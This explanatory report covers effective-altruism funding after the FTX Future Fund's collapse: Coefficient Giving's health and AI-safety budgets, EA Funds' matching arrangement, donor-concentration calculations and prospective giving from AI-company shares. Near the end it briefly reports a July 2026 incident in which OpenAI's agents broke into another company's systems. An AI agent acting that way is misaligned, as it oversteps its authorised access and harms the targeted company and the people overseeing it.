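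Open Philanthropy later revised one of the comparisons behind its decision. In 2023, Berger and Oehlsen expected GiveWell's marginal grants to fall short of their own bar by 0% to 30%. Coefficient Giving's staff compared a new sample of grants for *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). They and GiveWell's researchers broadly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but the staff rated Coefficient Giving's own policy and research grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's researchers did.

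Staff gave both views equal weight and raised the factor for converting GiveWell's estimates into their own units from 1.18 to 1.6. They also found that health benefits made up 77% of the value of GiveWell's grants, not 50%. This mattered because Coefficient Giving weights health 25% more heavily than GiveWell does. The two corrections combine as

(1.6 / 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 1.44.

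GiveWell's grants therefore looked 44% better than before. If the same correction had applied in 2023, it would have closed even a 30% gap. The cut may have been deeper than Open Philanthropy's own method justified, but this is uncertain because the new factor came from different grants and researchers.

### Spending on catastrophic risks after the review

Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar for catastrophic risks and aimed to roughly double its spending on them over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants. Doubling would take about 1.7 years if fundable opportunities grew at the estimated 50% a year, or just over three years at 25%. Berger had not decided whether to lower the bar or move money to another portfolio if growth stopped.

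| Year | AI safety, security and building up the field | Biosecurity | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $198 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $416 million |
| 2026 | On course for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Over $1.15 billion |

These totals come from Coefficient Giving and may leave out some AI policy grants. There is no matching figure for 2023, when spending on catastrophic risks hardly grew. Spending doubled in 2025, whether measured from 2024 or from the $157 million a year of published longtermist grants before the review.

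The split between portfolios probably changed little before 2025. AI and biosecurity made up about 30% of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2024, close to their historical share, and about 40% in 2025. The total grew by more than 50% over that year, from roughly $670 million to over $1 billion.

An outside tally also suggests a slow start. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) adds up published grants from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and three smaller sources, adjusted for inflation. A reader calculated from its figures that longtermist funding fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while global health funding fell by 9%. The databases leave out unpublished grants, so longtermist funding may not have fallen, but the figures show no sign of a large shift away from health by 2024.

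Spending then grew much faster than planned. In March 2026 Berger still thought that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow later. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, more than in all of 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside guide for applicants and donors, forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026.

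The loss of the Future Fund's money explains little of this later increase. Coefficient Giving attributed the increase to faster AI progress and the prospect of new donors. Staff also changed their procedures so that most grants needed approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. The experience of 2024 suggests that a larger budget was not enough without more people and a faster process.

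### The health bar comes down again

In March 2024, the assets behind the 2023 decision were about 25% below their end-of-2021 level. By December 2025, Good Ventures' assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. If the two measures cover the same money, the assets had returned to about their end-of-2021 level.

| Date | Assets, with the end of 2021 as 100 | Health bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
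|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About 67 | Just over 2,000x | $300 million for 2023 to 2025 |
| December 2025 | Roughly 100 to 110 | About 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | No figure published | About 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026 |

The bar for grants barely changed while the assets recovered. Coefficient Giving explained that it kept finding strong grants through its newer health programmes, so it could spend more without accepting much weaker ones.

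Coefficient Giving halved the bar seven months later. The main reason, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), was that staff now expected far more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and others. If good projects will be easier to fund later, a dollar does more good now than it will then. Coefficient Giving called the $1 billion a one-off surge.

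The comparison with GiveWell had also reversed. A bar of 1,000x corresponded to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell still used a bar of 6x. By that measure, GiveWell's marginal grant was about a third better than Coefficient Giving's, which was a reason to send GiveWell more money. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its total grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025.

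Coefficient Giving was again lowering its bar for grants because it expected money from other donors, as it had when FTX was rich. This time it warned that the forecast depended on extremely volatile assets and that the money might never arrive. The risk is also smaller for bed nets than it was for Wytham Abbey, because a child protected this year still benefits if the new donors do not appear. The risk is larger for charities that hire staff because they expect more money.

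Berger said in 2024 that he expected to revisit the split between the portfolios before the end of 2026, but as of early December, Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published such a review. The July decision changed the bar for health grants and the amount for GiveWell, but did not set a new split between health and catastrophic risks. Berger wrote in March 2026 that nearly every fund had a larger budget that year, so staff could pay less attention to balancing the value of the last dollar spent in each. He added that some choices between portfolios still meant taking money from one to give to another.

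### Critics from both sides

The strongest objection on behalf of health is that the funding was too uneven. Coefficient Giving's own modelling generally supports spreading health funding evenly over time, but its commitments to GiveWell fell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, then rose to $1 billion. A donor who had known the total in advance could have given $325 million in each year from 2023 to 2026, close to the 2022 amount. Nobody in 2023 could have known how much the donors' assets would recover, but Open Philanthropy could have made a smaller cut while it waited to find out.

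Other critics wanted more variety within global health. A commenter on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) suggested funding other charity evaluators, including the Happier Lives Institute, which compares programmes by how much they improve life satisfaction. The commenter also mentioned family planning and economic growth. Coefficient Giving already had a fund for growth in poorer countries, but because it relies so heavily on GiveWell, GiveWell's judgements about evidence influence a large part of the health portfolio.

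In *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, Dalva called the additional money for GiveWell a bad decision because he expected donations for AI, biosecurity, American democracy and some new technologies to do much more good over ten years. Another user pointed to worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving's practice of dividing money among different moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one that currently looks best. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how far this applies to GiveWell. Berger sees some additional value in GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants, while Otis Reid, who leads the health portfolio, thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already account for that value.

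Dalva's objection is weakened by the fact that money wasn't the only limit on AI and biosecurity grants. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that the main limit was staff time, and GiveWell could distribute a large sum without using much of that time. Moving the whole $1 billion to AI would probably have meant weaker grants or a long wait.

Some people working on catastrophic risks were instead concerned about funding for work outside AI. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* wrote that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had downsized massively, and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also shrunk. The commenter asked where the money outside AI was going. The spreadsheet's author replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy's grants. Most of the growth in the overall budget for catastrophic risks went to AI, so it did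 not necessarily help these groups.

Outsiders now have fewer ways to check such claims. When Dalva asked whether Coefficient Giving published a yearly overview of its giving, another user answered that it had done so as Open Philanthropy but now listed only selected grants.

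## What the collapse showed about dependence on a few donors

When Open Philanthropy still published most of its grants, several people added them up along with other funders' grants. Their totals give a rough idea of how much the field relied on Open Philanthropy before the Future Fund failed, and how much that reliance grew afterwards.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the money

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives 2022 totals for AI safety of about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants with money from many donors. Open Philanthropy provided 62% of the four funders' combined $117 million, or 86% if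 the Future Fund is excluded.

The Future Fund's $32 million covers grants up to August 2022, and the fund may not have paid all of them. The four totals leave out safety research inside AI companies, which the post's author estimated at $32 million a year, and about $3 million from universities and individuals. Including these lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 48% with the Future Fund and 61% without it. The higher percentages, which exclude this spending, better reflect a grantee's options, because a researcher who had lost funding could not apply to a company's internal budget.

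Known funding for effective altruism community building in 2022 was about $141 million. Open Philanthropy gave $66 million of that directly, and the Future Fund gave $43 million. The total includes only part of some research institutes' budgets and may miss up to half of the major individual donors.

The original 2022 version of *Historical EA funding data*, by contrast, showed $97 million of longtermist grants from the Future Fund by the middle of that year and only $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. But Open Philanthropy often took months to publish a grant, and its labels misled at least one reader, who concluded that the Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy had. The spreadsheet's author replied that Open Philanthropy's downloadable file kept only one label per grant, so an AI grant of more than $13 million appeared only as "Longtermism".

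| Grants included | Open Philanthropy's share | Share without the Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2022, four funders | 62% | 86% |
| AI safety, 2022, with companies, universities and individuals | 48% | 61% |
| Community building, 2022 | 47% | 68% |
| Longtermist grants published by mid-2022 | 30% | 100% |
| AI safety, 2023, three funders | None | 57% |

A common way to summarise such shares is the effective number of funders,

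N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is one funder's share. If four funders give equal amounts, N is 4. If one of them gives nearly everything, N is close to 1. For AI safety in 2022, N was 2.1 with the Future Fund and 1.3 without it.

The effective number of donors was 2.1 again in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants rose to about $30 million, while Open Philanthropy's fell to about $46 million and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. The field had quickly found another large second donor, but total funding was about a third lower than in 2022. Some of Open Philanthropy's decline may be due to timing, since a multi-year grant can appear entirely in its first year.

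All these counts include only the funders their authors knew about, which makes the largest funder look more dominant than it was. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) at first reported a steady decline in effective altruist funding since 2022. Jacco withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied figures for other funders, such as Founders Pledge and Longview.

### EA Funds in 2023

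An applicant rejected by Open Philanthropy could still try EA Funds, which included the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. But in 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's. It also paid EA Funds' running costs. The chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel, who sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds.

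Other donations fell after FTX failed. Parikh attributed this partly to losses on cryptocurrencies and technology shares. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for funding grants twice after November 2022, the second time because it was running short of cash.

In August 2023 Parikh announced in *EA Funds organisational update* that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the two funds a fixed grant. For six months it would instead give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. Both chairs would step down, and Parikh would report to a board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy.

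Linch Zhang (2023) and Parikh then appealed for donations, writing that the funds had an unexpectedly large shortage.

| Six-month figures | Long-Term Future Fund | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Target, including running costs | $6.2 million | $5.0 million |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |
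| Shortfall | $4.1 million | $3.8 million |
| Match used by 21 December 2023 | $3.5 million (all of it) | $1.3 million |

Parikh first calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund needed $1.27 million in extra donations, on top of the $720,000 already expected. But doubling the combined $1.99 million gives almost $4 million, which is above the ceiling, so the fund would still have been about $500,000 short. In the later appeal, the request rose to about $2 million, which allowed for the ceiling and included running costs.

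Fund managers said good projects were waiting for money. Lawrence Chan wanted to finance a third to half of a batch of AI safety applications, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen there. Both were helping to raise money for the fund, but Habryka also told donors he had reservations about it and was unsure how useful more than about $2 million would be.

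By mid-September the two funds had raised about $1.1 million and $500,000 before matching. Zhang no longer considered either very short of money, although they were still $450,000 and $550,000 a month below their targets. The Long-Term Future Fund used up its match by December, but Zhang did not expect the Infrastructure Fund to do so before the offer ended in January.

### How a match differs from a grant

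Zabel wrote that the match would amplify the choices of people outside Open Philanthropy who had judged the funds for themselves. She did not want readers to take the match as a strong endorsement. She also wanted to protect against Open Philanthropy's blind spots and give the funds time to find other supporters.

If outside donors give D million dollars, a fund's total under each arrangement is

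plain grant: D + 3.5

match: D + 2D, until the match reaches 3.5.

A two-to-one match of up to $3.5 million gives a fund as much as a plain $3.5 million grant only if outside donors give at least $1.75 million. If they give less, the fund receives less than it would from the grant, and the size of the shortfall depends on those donors. The Infrastructure Fund's $1.3 million match implies about $650,000 in donations, for a total of about $1.95 million. With the same donations and a plain $3.5 million grant, it would have had about $4.15 million.

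A match also makes it harder for Open Philanthropy's money to replace other people's. Under the match, Open Philanthropy gave two dollars more for each extra dollar from an outside donor, whereas under the old arrangement that dollar could have led it to give a dollar less.

With matching, the funds still depended financially on Open Philanthropy. It matched donations two to one, so it supplied two thirds of the matched total. That was lower than its 84% share of the Infrastructure Fund's funding in 2022 but higher than its 40% share of the Long-Term Future Fund's. Open Philanthropy also set the ratio, the ceiling and the deadline, and it expected the funds to operate much as they had before. A fund that tried something very different might lose the match, so the funds' independence was mainly over individual grants.

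Open Philanthropy did not match gifts from donors who gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give the wider field more than $20 million a year. Zabel feared that matching these gifts would make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. Excluding these donors was consistent with her aim, but it ruled out some of the people who could have closed the funding gap fastest.

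A small fund can depend heavily on a few part-time managers even if it has many donors, and money was only one of the funds' later difficulties. hbesceli reported in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (2024) that the Infrastructure Fund had enough money for its current applications, then added in May 2025 that money was tighter again. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers later decided to step back and close it. EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a similar purpose and new leadership.

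### When one donor fails

The Future Fund provided 27% of the AI safety money and 30% of the community-building money in the four-funder count for 2022. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, published in October 2023, estimated that longtermist work had lost potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Much of that was money people had expected but had not been receiving.

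Having more donors can make a field safer, even if it does not reduce the average loss. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. A field with one donor has a 5% chance of losing everything. With ten equal, unrelated donors, it has about a 40% chance of losing at least one, but each failure removes only a tenth of the budget. The average loss is 5% of the budget in both cases. With ten donors, though, those that remain can cover some of the gap, and few organisations have to close at once.

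### Two fortunes in the same market

Several donors can also suffer large losses at the same time. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, written in November 2022, estimated that the fortunes available to effective altruism had peaked at nearly $50 billion, including about $24 billion from Bankman-Fried. Losing all of his share and half of the rest would leave about $13 billion, a fall of roughly three quarters. Zhang's estimate that the available money had halved twice in 2022 implies the same fall. Both estimates are rough, and Moskovitz pointed out that Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's figure.

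Of the two fortunes, only Open Philanthropy's fell mainly because of the stock market. But the smaller donors to EA Funds also lost money on technology shares and cryptocurrencies, so many people who might have helped had less to give.

A standard formula from finance shows why this matters. Suppose n donors are equally rich, the wealth of each typically swings by σ in a year, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The combined wealth typically swings by

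σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

| Number of donors | Typical yearly swing if fortunes are unrelated | Typical yearly swing if the correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 47% |
| 7 | 19% | 46% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% |

Adding even a few donors makes total funding much steadier if their fortunes are unrelated, but relying on twenty donors whose fortunes mostly rise and fall together is hardly safer than relying on one.

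### Plans built on promised money

Berger wrote that Future Fund grantees had made decisions based on promises that never materialised. Kettnaker had started a four-year doctorate, and Zhang's team was designing projects for a donor that no longer existed. Open Philanthropy had also relied on the money when it set its own bar for grants, though it had far more savings than the grantees.

The collapse affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund. In autumn 2022, before FTX failed, EA Germany asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to pay for a community manager in Berlin. The centre welcomed a search for candidates but did not guarantee the money. After November it had less to spend and chose other priorities, and the leading candidates learned that there was no job. A former organiser said the centre had withdrawn a commitment, but the centre replied that it had never made one.

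Both accounts could be sincere, because people may treat encouragement to hire as a promise when money is plentiful and see the difference only when it runs out. The evidence for this harm is mostly anecdotal, so it is hard to say how common or how serious it was.

### One funder's judgement

After November 2022, project survival depended largely on meeting Open Philanthropy's funding bar. Open Philanthropy also influenced the fundraising targets in EA Funds' appeal. The Infrastructure Fund's target of $800,000 a month was based on an estimate of how much of its past spending would have met Open Philanthropy's bar. Asya Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the Long-Term Future Fund, had estimated the bar used to set that fund's target.

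Parikh hoped that a more independent EA Funds would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) gives some evidence that people were reluctant to do so. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, recalls strategy meetings in which charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He also quotes Coefficient Giving's statement that it can typically recommend to outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This gap suggests that Good Ventures leaves some strong projects unfunded for reasons other than cost-effectiveness.

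*A qualitative case for LTFF* made a similar complaint about other funders. It said some accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record, and many avoided controversial projects. This was part of an argument for giving the fund more money, but it identifies specific kinds of applicants who might have no other source of funding.

A list of projects that did well with other donors' money after Open Philanthropy rejected them would be better evidence, but no such list appears to exist. The known cases show that charities listened closely to one funder's opinion, but not how often that opinion was wrong.

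### The advantages of one large funder

Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded grantees six days after the Future Fund's team resigned. It could move quickly because it already had staff, money and a legal team. One office could also compare many requests, and grantees had to apply only once. But these advantages came from Open Philanthropy's size and didn't depend on it being the only large funder, so a second funder of the same size could have acted as fast.

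Smaller donors replaced only some of the lost money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants grew by $23 million in 2023, more than two thirds of what the Future Fund had promised to AI safety in 2022. The response was weaker elsewhere, and the Infrastructure Fund did not attract enough donations to use up a two-to-one match.

Lewars acknowledges that having several funders also has drawbacks. Two funders may each give a charity the full amount it needs, or spend time coordinating to avoid this. New funders would compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers, and their early decisions would probably be worse. If they all hired from the same circle, they might share the same blind spots anyway.

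His most serious concern is the unilateralist's curse. When any of several funders can start a project alone, the most optimistic funder decides whether it happens. Suppose every applicant applies to every funder, and each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects and wrongly approves 5% of harmful ones.

| Independent funders | Good projects that all of them reject | Harmful projects that at least one approves |
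|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 15 | Almost none | 54% |

Most of the benefit comes from adding a second and a third funder, but the danger keeps growing as more are added. Lewars similarly wants a handful of professional funders who compare notes, not hundreds. He expects fewer than 15 organisations of Coefficient Giving's size, but on these assumptions even 15 would be too many unless they shared their concerns about risky projects.

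### Efforts to find more donors

Several people tried to widen the donor base in 2023. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reported five new grantmaking bodies since January, including Meta Charity Funders. EA Funds planned an AI safety programme for people who cared about AI but not about effective altruism. Parikh and Zhang also wanted to look for opportunities instead of waiting for applications.

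Extra money alone would not have helped in every area, because Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams were already short of staff. A new donor with its own staff would have been more useful than one that gave through Open Philanthropy.

Berger wrote in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy wanted a broader range of funders in AI safety and was working to help them get involved. He planned to try a fund with several donors that year. The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, says that in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million, about a fifth of the total. Its team for working with such donors grew from two people to ten, and it chose its new name partly to reflect this work.

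These donors make Coefficient Giving less reliant on one fortune, so if Good Ventures stopped giving, some projects that would otherwise close would survive. The donors do less to reduce reliance on one set of advisers, because the same staff recommend the grants. A project those staff disliked would still have to find funding elsewhere.

An AI safety project seeking funding has more funders to approach than in 2022. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Manifund, which publishes its grants, can make them within days and lets regrantors decide independently, much as the Future Fund did. Another organisation, which began by training people in AI safety, started making fast grants in 2026.

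Coefficient Giving still dominates AI safety funding, though no complete count for 2026 exists. Lewars writes that it gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder, and he names Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the others. If each of these four gave a tenth as much as Coefficient Giving, it would provide 71% of the five funders' combined giving. That is between its 57% share in 2023 and the 86% it would have had in 2022 without the Future Fund, but the estimate leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and other possible donors.

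### New fortunes from AI companies

A much larger change may come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Giving away a tenth of the founders' pledge each year would amount to about $11 billion, more than five times the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to give in 2026.

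In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, though much of its work is outside AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two companies' wealth could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy.

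The new donors would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but most of the new donors' wealth would rise and fall together. Anthropic's seven founders all hold shares in the same company, so the correlation in the formula above is close to 1 for them, and having seven donors hardly makes the total less volatile. OpenAI's shares would probably fall in many of the same circumstances. Moskovitz, by contrast, has been gradually moving his money out of Meta.

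TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if AI shares paid for outside checks on AI companies, a crash could also cut the budget just when those checks were most needed. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, did such work when it helped investigate a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A crash caused by slower AI progress might reduce the need for scrutiny, but one that followed a serious accident would increase it.

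These donors may also be reluctant to pay for work that could hurt their own companies. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, which supports his claim. The claim would be harder to defend if Anthropic's founders and staff became its main donors.

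Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges do not appear to be legally binding. Pollard found that charities were not counting on an immediate windfall. This is sensible, because a charity that hired staff now with the expectation of money next year would take much the same risk as the Future Fund's grantees did. These donors could lower that risk by selling some shares early and putting the proceeds into a foundation with varied investments, which Bankman-Fried never did.

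Lewars advises them to divide their giving between Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and several smaller grantmakers. He admits that the advisory firm and small fund he runs could benefit. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together directed about $1.4 billion in 2025, and he doubts that either can more than double its grants in a year. Even if both doubled, their combined $2.8 billion would be less than a tenth of what Ransohoff expects, so much of the money would have to go through other organisations or wait.
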